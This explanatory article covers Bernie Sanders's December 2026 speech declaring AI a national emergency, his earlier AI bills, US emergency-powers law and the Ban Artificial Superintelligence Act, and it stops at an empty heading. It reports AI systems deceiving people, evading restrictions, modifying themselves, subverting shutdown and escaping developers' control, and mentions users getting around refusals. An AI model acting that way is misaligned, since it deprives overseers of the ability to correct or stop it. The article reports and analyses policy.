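# Bernie Sanders's declaration that AI is a "national emergency"

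## The Senate speech of 2 December 2026 and the year before it

On Wednesday 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the United States Senate that artificial intelligence (AI) is a national emergency. He asked Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. No vote followed, and the speech did not change the law, since only the president can formally declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) pointed out the same day in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders already had a bill before Congress that would do what he asked, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It had not advanced since reaching the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and he plans to introduce it again in 2027, when a newly elected Congress takes over.

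Sanders has sat in the Senate since 2007. He belongs to no party but works with the Democrats, whose presidential nomination he sought in 2016 and 2020, and he became known for economic causes such as public health insurance and stronger trade unions. He has used the Senate floor this way before. In December 2010 he spoke for more than eight and a half hours against an extension of tax cuts for the wealthy. The speech made him a national figure, Gioino recalls, but the tax deal still passed. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, so in January Sanders should return as chair of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which would let him hold hearings. But his AI bill went to a different committee.

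### What Sanders told the Senate

Sanders's office published the text as "Prepared Remarks: Sanders Declares a National Emergency on AI", and Targeted News Service also carried the release. Press quotations from the prepared text match those from the floor where they overlap. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), the fullest press account, mistakenly puts the speech on a Tuesday. The speech lasted 13 minutes, according to *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation* (Chastain, 2026), a hostile post on a conservative blog.

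Sanders began with the economy and the possible loss of many millions of jobs. He also spoke of privacy, children's emotional well-being and democracy. He then raised a series of outages that had disrupted banking, air travel and email a few weeks earlier, and said they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, health care, water and electricity. The Trump administration has said that the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Sanders's greatest fear was for human survival. He said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people and that "there is a real possibility that AI could escape human control".

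Sanders relied on experts for this last and largest claim, telling the Senate that he is not an expert but listens to experts. He cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose research underlies modern AI. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), written with advance access to his prepared remarks, lists several more names, including Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; Elon Musk of xAI; Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta; and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Amodei, Musk and Wang are executives at companies that build the technology, so they know the systems at first hand, but they have also continued to build them.

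Sanders used these warnings to argue for precaution. He granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced and that AI might develop safely, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry". He compared AI to a toy that injures children, which would be investigated, and to a restaurant whose food makes customers sick, which any state would close. Congress, he said, was instead letting companies develop and deploy a product that might kill everyone "without even the most basic safeguards". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) opens with that line.

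The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because in both of his examples the authorities act after someone has been harmed. Sanders wants Congress to act before the harm he fears most, based on a prediction. Drug licensing would have been a closer parallel, since a company must show that a drug is safe before selling it. But licensing allows a product to be sold once it has passed the tests, so that parallel supports the pause, which would end when safety rules are in place, better than it supports a permanent ban.

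Sanders tried to head off the charge that he is against technology. "I am not a Luddite", he said, according to the prepared text quoted in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026). He allowed that AI under democratic control could help in health care and scientific research. He also claimed the voters' backing. In the November elections they had passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centers, the large computing facilities on which AI runs, and Sanders called this "an unmistakable message". The message is less clear than he suggested, because people vote against a data center near their homes for many reasons, including electricity bills, and such votes are weak evidence that they expect AI to end the human race. Giella cites more direct evidence, a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy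 humanity.

### The terms of the argument

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To train a model, they run a program with a vast number of adjustable settings on enormous quantities of text and other data, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the settings until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the data and decide what counts as doing well, but they do not write the model's behavior line by line, and they cannot simply inspect its settings to learn what it will do in a new situation. The worry about control stems from these limits on specifying and predicting a model's behavior. Training also requires many specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which is why data centers feature so prominently in Sanders's earlier proposals.

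Machines have long outdone people at particular tasks. A chess program can beat every living player but do nothing else. Current AI models have a far wider range and surpass most people at many tasks. A superintelligence would be better than people at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research.

This is why there is interest in recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. While people do the research, progress is limited by how fast they can think up and test ideas. If models designed their successors, each generation might take less time to develop than the last and be better at designing the next. Nobody knows how fast this would go. Good ideas may get harder to find faster than models get better at finding them, and some steps would still have to wait for new chips or long experiments. But even a moderate speed-up would leave people less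 time to examine one model before it started designing the next. In the post that Giella quotes, Wang doubted that humanity could keep control of the process if it ran without any constraint.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. People also use the phrase loosely for a possibly serious incident in which a model breaks out of the computer environment where its developer is testing it, but the developer notices, stops it and repairs the damage. When Sanders speaks of extinction, he has in mind a system that nobody can stop, because it can foresee and defeat any attempt.

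Together, these terms describe the sequence of events that Sanders fears. Frontier developers build models that can do AI research, the models improve themselves until they reach superintelligence, and people then find the models impossible to restrain. A person can accept the first part and doubt the rest. Sanders demands a pause, which would stop companies from developing stronger models now, and a ban, which would forbid the superintelligence at the end of the sequence.

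### From jobs to human survival, October 2025 to December 2026

Gioino calls the speech the "most biting move yet" in a campaign that Sanders has run for more than a year. The campaign's demands have escalated over that time. Sanders was already writing about the fear of machines taking over in the months after his first big AI report, as one item in a list that began with the economy. Over the next year that fear moved to the top of the list, and his remedies changed with it.

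The campaign's first landmark was a staff report that Sanders published on 6 October 2025, warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. His office announced it in *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. To get the number, the staff used ChatGPT to estimate how much of the work in each occupation machines could take over.

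This is a poor way to make a forecast. A chatbot's answer draws on what people have already written about automation, and it can shift with the wording of the question. A list of tasks that a machine could do is also not a count of jobs lost, because employers have to find the machine cheaper than the worker, customers have to accept it, and some new work appears. American employers have roughly 160 million people on their payrolls, so the figure of 100 million implies that about six jobs in ten could go. A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which The Independent cited that December beside Sanders's own warnings, put the share of current jobs that AI could replace at a little over 11 percent. The MIT study covered what AI could already do, while the Senate staff considered a decade of further progress, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The 100 million is best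 taken as a rough guess at how many jobs are exposed to automation. The report's remedies came from labor politics, among them a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, and Congress enacted none of them.

Some time after the report, Sanders wrote an article for The Guardian titled *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He described the changes he expected in the economy, politics, warfare, emotional life, the environment and the raising of children, then raised a "very real fear" that "a super-intelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet". He also complained that Congress was discussing AI far too little. The article already contains most of the themes of the December 2026 speech, as well as the word "unprecedented".

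On 16 December 2025, Sanders said in a post on X that he would push for a moratorium on building the data centers behind the "unregulated sprint" to develop AI, though there was not yet a bill to impose one. A moratorium, he wrote in the post, which 3DTested's *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction* reproduces, would "give democracy a chance to catch up". The accompanying video covered who was pushing AI, what it would do to the working class, and how children were coming to rely on it for emotional support, but human survival was not one of its three points. Later that month, Sanders told CNN that he was thinking seriously about a moratorium and that the idea of AI running the world no longer seemed so outrageous. Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, argued for criminal liability for companies whose chatbots encourage young people to kill themselves. RSN's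 *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’* describes the two senators' remarks as a rare convergence of left and right.

Sanders went to California in February 2026, where he met senior technology executives and then spoke at Stanford University alongside Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley. He wanted to "slow this thing down", according to a Guardian article that his office republished as *‘Slow this thing down’*, and he repeated his call for a moratorium. On 25 February he described AI and robotics on the Senate floor as part of the most profound technological revolution in world history, according to the Congressional Record (2026), the official transcript of debates. He discussed job losses first, then superintelligence and loss of control, as he would again in December.

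The moratorium became a bill in late March, when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 in the Senate). The bill would immediately halt construction of new AI data centers until strong national safeguards were in place, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The safeguards would have to prevent mass job losses and stop companies from releasing products that threaten working families' health, people's privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity". The bill would also bar exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections for people, workers and the environment.

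Targeting data centers is practical because they are large, take years to plan and are impossible to hide from their neighbors, so inspectors could tell whether a company was obeying. But the moratorium would have restricted AI only indirectly. Companies could go on training stronger models in their existing data centers, and they could get more out of the same chips by improving their methods. The moratorium would have slowed the growth of the whole industry without forbidding any particular kind of AI, however dangerous. Congress has not passed it, and its success has been local and political. Curi notes that Sanders took up the cause well before opposition to data centers became a force in elections. Voters then approved the 46 measures in November.

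By the March announcement, Sanders was warning of human extinction. VTDigger's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data center production* (2026) reported him saying at the launch that AI was "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race". A halt to new data center construction does not fit that warning well, because the handful of companies that might build an uncontrollable machine could keep working. Sanders connected the warning to the halt that spring in a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. He recalled that in 2023 more than 1,000 AI experts had asked developers to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. He blamed the lack of action on the AI industry, which he said had spent more than $185 million to prevent action. He presented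 his own moratorium as a way to buy time to make AI safe. But the experts had asked for a stop to AI development itself, which Sanders had not yet put into a bill.

Sanders also sought international cooperation on AI. In the spring he brought American and Chinese scientists together at the US Capitol, where, he said afterwards, they warned that the world was "woefully unprepared" for uncontrolled AI development. On 11 May, ahead of talks between President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he welcomed the plan to discuss AI and urged the two men to let top scientists share technical information and to agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). The statement was not binding, but it shows that Sanders had recognized that other countries might not stop if one country halted AI development.

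In June Sanders returned to economics with the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would give the public what Common Dreams quotes as "a direct ownership stake" in the country's largest AI companies, and Sanders proposed to pay Americans $1,000 a year from the fund. Congress has not enacted it. He spoke about AI on the Senate floor again on 22 June. Such speeches usually lead to little, and the Congressional Record shows that the majority leader, John Thune, had arranged for the Senate to adjourn as soon as Sanders finished. The fund fits awkwardly with his next proposal, a halt to the companies' most advanced work, because the dividend depends on the companies doing well and a halt would presumably reduce their value. One can support both by holding that the public should own whatever AI remains once the dangerous kind is ruled out, but the fund treats AI mainly as wealth to share.

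On 10 August Sanders proposed a different remedy. He wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to stop AI development. "Stop building machines that humans cannot control", he told them in the letter, which was first published in Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). His reasons were recent events. Companies had lost control of AI models in several incidents that summer, and researchers had used AI to create new viruses, according to Berkemeyer in *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies ‘Pause AI Development’ ‘In The Interest Of Humanity’*. His central demand was no longer about jobs. He ended the letter with a threat that if the three men did not act, "my colleagues and I in the US Senate will". In a newsletter the same month, *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, he asked his constituents for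 their opinions and gave his own, that the multibillionaires who own the AI companies must not be allowed to "play God".

The timing probably has two explanations. The incidents gave Sanders examples he had lacked in the spring, when the case for loss of control rested mostly on experts' predictions. An election was also three months away, and Axios presented the letter as part of a playbook that was already shaping how some candidates talked about AI. But Sanders had been warning about machines taking control for months before the incidents, so the election can at most explain why he pressed harder when he did.

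The letter did not lead to a general pause. On 3 September OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and on the same day Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and again demanded a pause. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Common Dreams reported that he had called a bipartisan briefing for senators, to be held on 16 September, at which three experts would speak on what he termed the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Besides the ban, it would halt work on advanced AI until new federal safety rules are in place and create a federal department to oversee the technology. In a statement released by Sanders's office, Casar complained that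 cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

This bill was the first of Sanders's proposals to match his warnings. The earlier ones dealt with AI's effects on workers, its data centers and its profits. The September bill would forbid companies to build a certain kind of machine, regardless of who owned it or how many people it employed. It sat in committee for the rest of the autumn. The speech on 2 December repeated the bill's two main demands and added only the claim of a national emergency, a phrase that can have legal consequences in the United States when a president uses it.

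## What declaring a national emergency does in US law

In US law, a president's declaration of a national emergency activates powers that Congress has already written into other statutes. There are more than a hundred such powers, and most are unavailable without a declaration. Sanders's speech activated none of them, because a senator can only urge others to act.

Sanders said, "In my view AI is a national emergency", and asked Congress for "immediate and bold action". Congress could pass a pause or a ban as an ordinary bill, with or without an emergency, so the phrase added nothing to his request in legal terms.

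### How an emergency begins and ends

In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from 1933. Congress responded with the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), which set a procedure for declaring and ending emergencies.

To declare a national emergency, the president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The National Emergencies Act doesn't define a national emergency, so the president largely decides what counts as one. But a proclamation confers no powers by itself. The president must also name the statutes under which the government will act, either in the proclamation or in an executive order. Sanders's declaration therefore has no legal effect, and a president's declaration on AI wouldn't either unless the president also named a statute.

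While the emergency lasts, the president must keep a file of significant orders and report to Congress on spending every six months. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. Presidents routinely renew emergencies. POGO, a watchdog group that wants emergencies to require congressional approval, has counted more than 40 in force.

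Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution. The Act sets short deadlines so that a hostile committee can't block a resolution by delaying it, and directs each house to meet every six months to consider a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023) explains that both houses treat the vote as optional. The president's veto is a greater obstacle, because overriding it takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the override failed. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, with a resolution that President Biden signed.

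### What a presidential emergency on AI could reach

If a president followed Sanders and proclaimed a national emergency on AI, the order would almost certainly cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This 1977 law is at the center of the modern American sanctions system, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey and Rennack, 2024). *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, by the legal research institute LawAI, reviews the laws a president might use, though it predates the latest court rulings. It reports that IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared by then under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

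IEEPA applies only to "unusual and extraordinary" threats that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president can act only where a foreign country or foreign national has some interest in the property or transaction. Within those limits, the president has severe powers, including prohibiting a transaction outright. LawAI suggests a president might require foreign companies to meet safety standards before selling AI in the United States, or American companies to pass safety evaluations before selling AI subscriptions overseas. But the law exempts "informational materials", and nobody knows whether a court would decide that these include a model's weights, the settings that training produces.

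This law is poorly suited to Sanders's fear that American companies will lose control of machines they build at home. To apply it to a company that trains a model with its own staff in its own data center, the government would have to find a foreign element. Its lawyers could point to overseas shareholders or the risk that foreign spies will steal the finished model. Either argument might support rules on investment or security, but neither is a reason to stop the training itself.

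Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs on imports from around the world. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The statute lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority reasoned that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. The ruling limited what a president may do in an emergency but did not overturn the two declarations.

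The ruling does not decide whether an AI order would be legal. IEEPA's list of powers includes "prohibit", so a president who banned an AI deal with a foreign company would have a much stronger legal case than Trump had for tariffs. It is less clear that a president could use IEEPA to stop a company from training a model in the US. The official summary of the decision describes the listed powers as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and such a company is not obviously either.

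Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording before accepting that Congress has given the executive a decision of great economic or political weight. They saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three found ordinary methods of interpretation sufficient and did not join that part of the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. A president who claimed the power to halt a major industry under a vaguely worded law would still have to address the doctrine.

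An older emergency power, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, does not require a foreign connection. It lets a president who has proclaimed a national emergency close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. LawAI thinks this could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers used for AI. But the provision concerns devices suitable for use as navigational aids, and applying it to AI would be unprecedented. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, neither this law nor IEEPA is a viable basis for making American companies submit their models to government review, because courts would probably reject such stretched readings.

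### Powers that need no emergency

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. A president can use it without declaring a national emergency, and Congress has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense". The Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the last extension ran through September 2026, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Trump invoked it the following month over energy shortfalls, so the administration evidently regards it as still in force.

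The Act's mildest power is to demand information. Biden used it in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training of powerful models and the results of safety tests. Trump rescinded that order in 2025. A much stronger part of the Act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Putting government orders first is routine in defense procurement. The other two powers are largely untested, as Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out.

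The president can also approve voluntary agreements among companies in the interest of national defense, and companies that carry them out gain a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI notes that such an agreement could pause the largest training runs or set a pace for them. This is the existing power closest to what Sanders asked of the companies in August, but it depends on their consent.

Export controls have their own permanent statute, passed in 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends controlled goods, software or technical data abroad. The department can impose a new requirement on a single company by letter, effective immediately. "Export" here includes showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. In June 2026 the department used these controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.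 This required no new emergency and was a far stronger intervention than anything Sanders's speech could bring about.

### Whether a president could stop a training run

No existing law clearly lets a president order an American company to stop training a model. Export controls can keep a finished model from foreign users, and a strict licensing rule might keep a company's foreign employees away from an unfinished one. That could badly disrupt training, but the company could continue with American staff.

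The Defense Production Act offers the most plausible route. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work over dangerous models. LawAI describes both options and calls the approach unprecedentedly aggressive. Critics of Biden's reporting rule objected that Congress wrote the Act to increase production, not restrict it. LawAI finds that objection legally dubious, and the allocation clause lets a president set whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. But a general halt would reverse the Act's usual purpose, and courts might well require clearer authorization from Congress, particularly after the tariff case.

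A company could also bring a constitutional challenge. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Model weights may deserve less protection, because they direct a machine and no person can read them. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of how to restrict dangerous AI, examines free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment as grounds for challenging AI regulation. A new statute would settle whether the government had authority from Congress, but a company could still challenge the restrictions on free-speech grounds.

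The uncertainty can also help the government. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wanted to force the company to supply AI on the government's terms, the opposite of stopping its work. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. OpenAI reportedly staggered the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, which fits the same pattern. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes that pattern as oversight through existing powers and informal coordination. A president who asked a company to pause might therefore get more cooperation than the statutes alone would suggest, at least until the company sued.

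### The emergency that already covers AI

The United States has had a national emergency partly about AI since 9 August 2023, when Biden signed Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). He found that "countries of concern" were advancing in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI in ways that threatened American security, and that American investment could help them. The order cites IEEPA and identifies a foreign threat, as that law requires. Its annex lists China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern.

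The resulting Treasury rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They prohibit some American investments in Chinese companies working on these technologies and require investors to notify the government of others. In December 2025 Congress wrote much of the program into law and extended it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new rules, and the existing ones apply until then, according to the law firm Steptoe. Trump extended the emergency for another year in a notice of 3 August 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026).

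Biden and Trump used the emergency to keep American money from strengthening China's AI, while Sanders wants to restrain American companies. The order's history is still somewhat encouraging for him, because a president acted first under emergency powers and Congress gave the policy a firmer legal basis a little over two years later. But members of Congress had been proposing limits on such investment for years, so they did not get the idea from the emergency.

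### The climate resolution and the politics of the word

Sanders had used the word "emergency" this way before. In July 2019, he and Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Earl Blumenauer, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a resolution for Congress to recognize a climate emergency. It called for a massive mobilization of national resources and labor to halt and reverse global warming. Both houses can adopt a concurrent resolution like this one to express an opinion, but it does not go to the president or become law. The resolution also included a disclaimer of any effect under the statutes that grant emergency powers.

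Neither house voted on it. In 2021 the same three lawmakers proposed a bill to make the president formally declare a climate emergency, and that failed too. Biden considered a declaration in 2022 but never issued one. That August, Congress approved large subsidies for clean energy through ordinary budget legislation, which depended on a hard-won deal within the Democratic Party. In January 2025 Trump used the formal power for nearly the opposite of what the lawmakers wanted, declaring a national energy emergency to speed up the production of oil, gas and other fuels.

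The AI speech was legally weaker than the climate resolution because it gave the Senate no text to adopt. It was politically more specific, though, because Sanders already had a detailed AI bill, while the resolution called for a mobilization without setting out the rules to achieve it.

Supporters can argue that such declarations are an easy way to set an agenda. Congress has far more problems than it can take up, and a senator who calls one an emergency is asking colleagues to put it first. Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, also without legal force, and Parliament adopted a binding net-zero emissions target the following month. The government's climate advisers were already preparing to recommend that target, so the declaration may have helped with the timing more than the substance. Curi describes Sanders as building a political playbook around human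 survival and a ban on superintelligence. A month before a new Congress is a sensible time to bid for its attention.

The objection to the phrase is that it blurs a legal term, since people who read that Sanders "declared a national emergency" could reasonably think that some power had come into effect. Conservatives and libertarians already complain that presidents stretch laws meant for war and crisis. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticizes the "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under presidents of both parties, and an opinion article in The Hill, *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, accused Biden of abusing that Act to regulate AI without Congress. Sanders is less open to this complaint than presidents because he asked Congress to legislate. Dozens of formal emergencies are in force, many renewed year after year, so presidents have done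 more than any senator to weaken the term's meaning. The confusion would do more harm if it led his supporters to press for a presidential declaration, which would give the White House strong powers over foreign dealings in AI but only doubtful ones over the American training runs that Sanders wants to stop.

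## What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, and outlaw any AI system with even one of six "precursor" traits, meaning abilities that could lead to superintelligence. The precursor clause may be the most drastic part, because AI systems already on sale seem to have several of the traits. Headlines in September focused on the ban, the pause and the prison terms.

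### Two definitions of superintelligence

An AI system would count as superintelligence under the Act if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes both definitions in much the same way.

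The sponsors' first definition was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary from Sanders and Casar's 3 September announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition included systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also counted "undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity, which might have covered an AI that was good at producing propaganda. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office the same day, used a different standard, describing the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". By the time the sponsors introduced the Act on 23 September, they had dropped "match" and changed "a broad range" to "most".

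Dropping "match" made a large difference because people in the field usually call AI that equals human reasoning artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and keep "superintelligence" for something beyond it, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. The September summary combined the two, so critics could fairly object that it confused human-level AI with superintelligence. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said the company's new model Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the ban described in the summary would have covered a product that customers could already use.

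The introduced wording resolves most, but not all, of that objection. A system that did slightly better than people at 51 percent of tasks would exceed human performance in most of them, but few people would call it a superintelligence. In an interview with Cappelletti, Sanders worried about a superintelligence that could "act independently of human control", but the general-ability definition does not require that independence. President Trump has made the word even vaguer by saying he would use "superintelligence" for AI in general, because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

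It is also unclear which humans the system has to beat. A model that can translate forty languages, draft a contract and write software would easily beat an average adult, but the standard is far higher if it has to beat the best specialist in each field. Ganglani (2026), a software engineer, is confident in the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no current model qualifies, because the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. But a model can fail at some simple tasks and still beat people at most tasks. To decide whether a model qualifies, a court would need an agreed list of tasks and a human score for each, and the definition as reported includes neither. The new department could provide them in its rules, though a company would want to know them before it started training.

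The definition about power is hard to apply because nobody can test directly whether a system could destroy humanity. Evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking or long-term planning. Ganglani worries that this definition would also cover a narrow model that is good at designing pathogens and little else. That seems doubtful, since such a model would be helping a person carry out a plan rather than planning and acting itself. It would more naturally come under the precursor clause, which deals with these lesser abilities one at a time.

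### The precursor traits and the prohibited acts

The Act defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call between them identify five, all of them capacities of an AI system:

- to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means helping people get further than they could without it
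- to deceive humans
- to modify its own functions

The sixth may concern resistance to being switched off. The 3 September press release gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of the dangerous abilities the ban would cover.

Of the five traits, only AI research and self-modification have an obvious connection to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Help with weapons is dangerous whether or not it leads to superintelligence. Deception is the broadest trait, because nearly any model that can write fiction or play a bluffing game can also mislead someone, so the Act would cover most chatbots if it covers every system capable of deception.

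The word "capacity" is important because a model that finds security holes for a bank could also find them for a thief. A company can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model may keep the underlying skill, and users regularly find ways around such refusals. This is a good reason to regulate what a system can do, not just what it usually does. However, the Act would not distinguish between useful and dangerous uses of the same skill.

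The Act would prohibit any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the listed traits, and deployment includes a company's internal use. Casar presented the list to reporters as a ban on such systems, and the writer Del Schlangen, who quotes from the Act in Reason, reads it the same way. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests something milder than a prohibition.

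This list of banned acts is longer than the one in the September summary, which mentioned only development and deployment of superintelligence. The rule against internal deployment matters because a company can use a new model in its own research months before releasing it to customers, and recursive self-improvement would happen during that internal use. The rule against funding could apply to investors who do no development themselves. The rule against possession is the most far-reaching, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If one of those models had a listed trait, a university or hobbyist with a copy would be breaking the law.

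### The pause and its threshold

The pause would apply to advanced AI, which the Act defines by the amount of computing used to train a system. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to Stan. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.

A simple rule gives the approximate figure for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

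Parameters are the model's adjustable settings, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it trains on. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the settings, for a total of about six.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Covered by the pause? |
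|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| 70 billion | 30 trillion | 1.26 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| 400 billion, of which 40 billion are active for each token | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

The top two rows are close to real models. In July 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The larger one exceeded the Act's threshold more than two years before Sanders introduced the Act, so "advanced AI" in this sense includes models well behind the best. The bottom row shows a common design in which only part of the model processes each token. This model has as many parameters as the one in the top row but needs a tenth of the computing.

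Training a model at the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is expensive but not rare. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI since 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost about $17 million, which a few dozen companies could easily afford but most university departments could not. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models at the same threshold pose "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties, but it does not halt their development. Biden's 2023 reporting order, since rescinded, set its main threshold ten times higher.

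Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so the models that fall under a fixed threshold get stronger every year. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's skill with far less computing power. The threshold also does not count computing done after training, although a finished model often does better if it has longer to work on a problem or if many copies work on it together.

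Further training of an existing model raises the question of whether earlier computation counts toward the threshold. Suppose a company finished a model at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations before the pause and then used another 10<sup>24</sup> to teach it to do AI research. The extra training would be illegal if regulators add the two together, but well under the threshold if they count only the new work, even though this late stage may be what makes the model dangerous. The threshold could also miss specialized models, since one trained on genetic sequences could stay below 10<sup>25</sup> operations and still help someone design a virus.

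The threshold would also cover harmless systems, such as a very large weather model. But a company can calculate before training whether a model will cross it, using the planned number of parameters and training tokens, and inspectors can check the result against the number of chips and how long they ran. Ability is harder to regulate this way because nobody can reliably predict how good a model will be at hacking, for example. The precursor clause, which has no computing threshold in any of the published accounts, could in principle cover small models that prove dangerous.

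### How the pause would end

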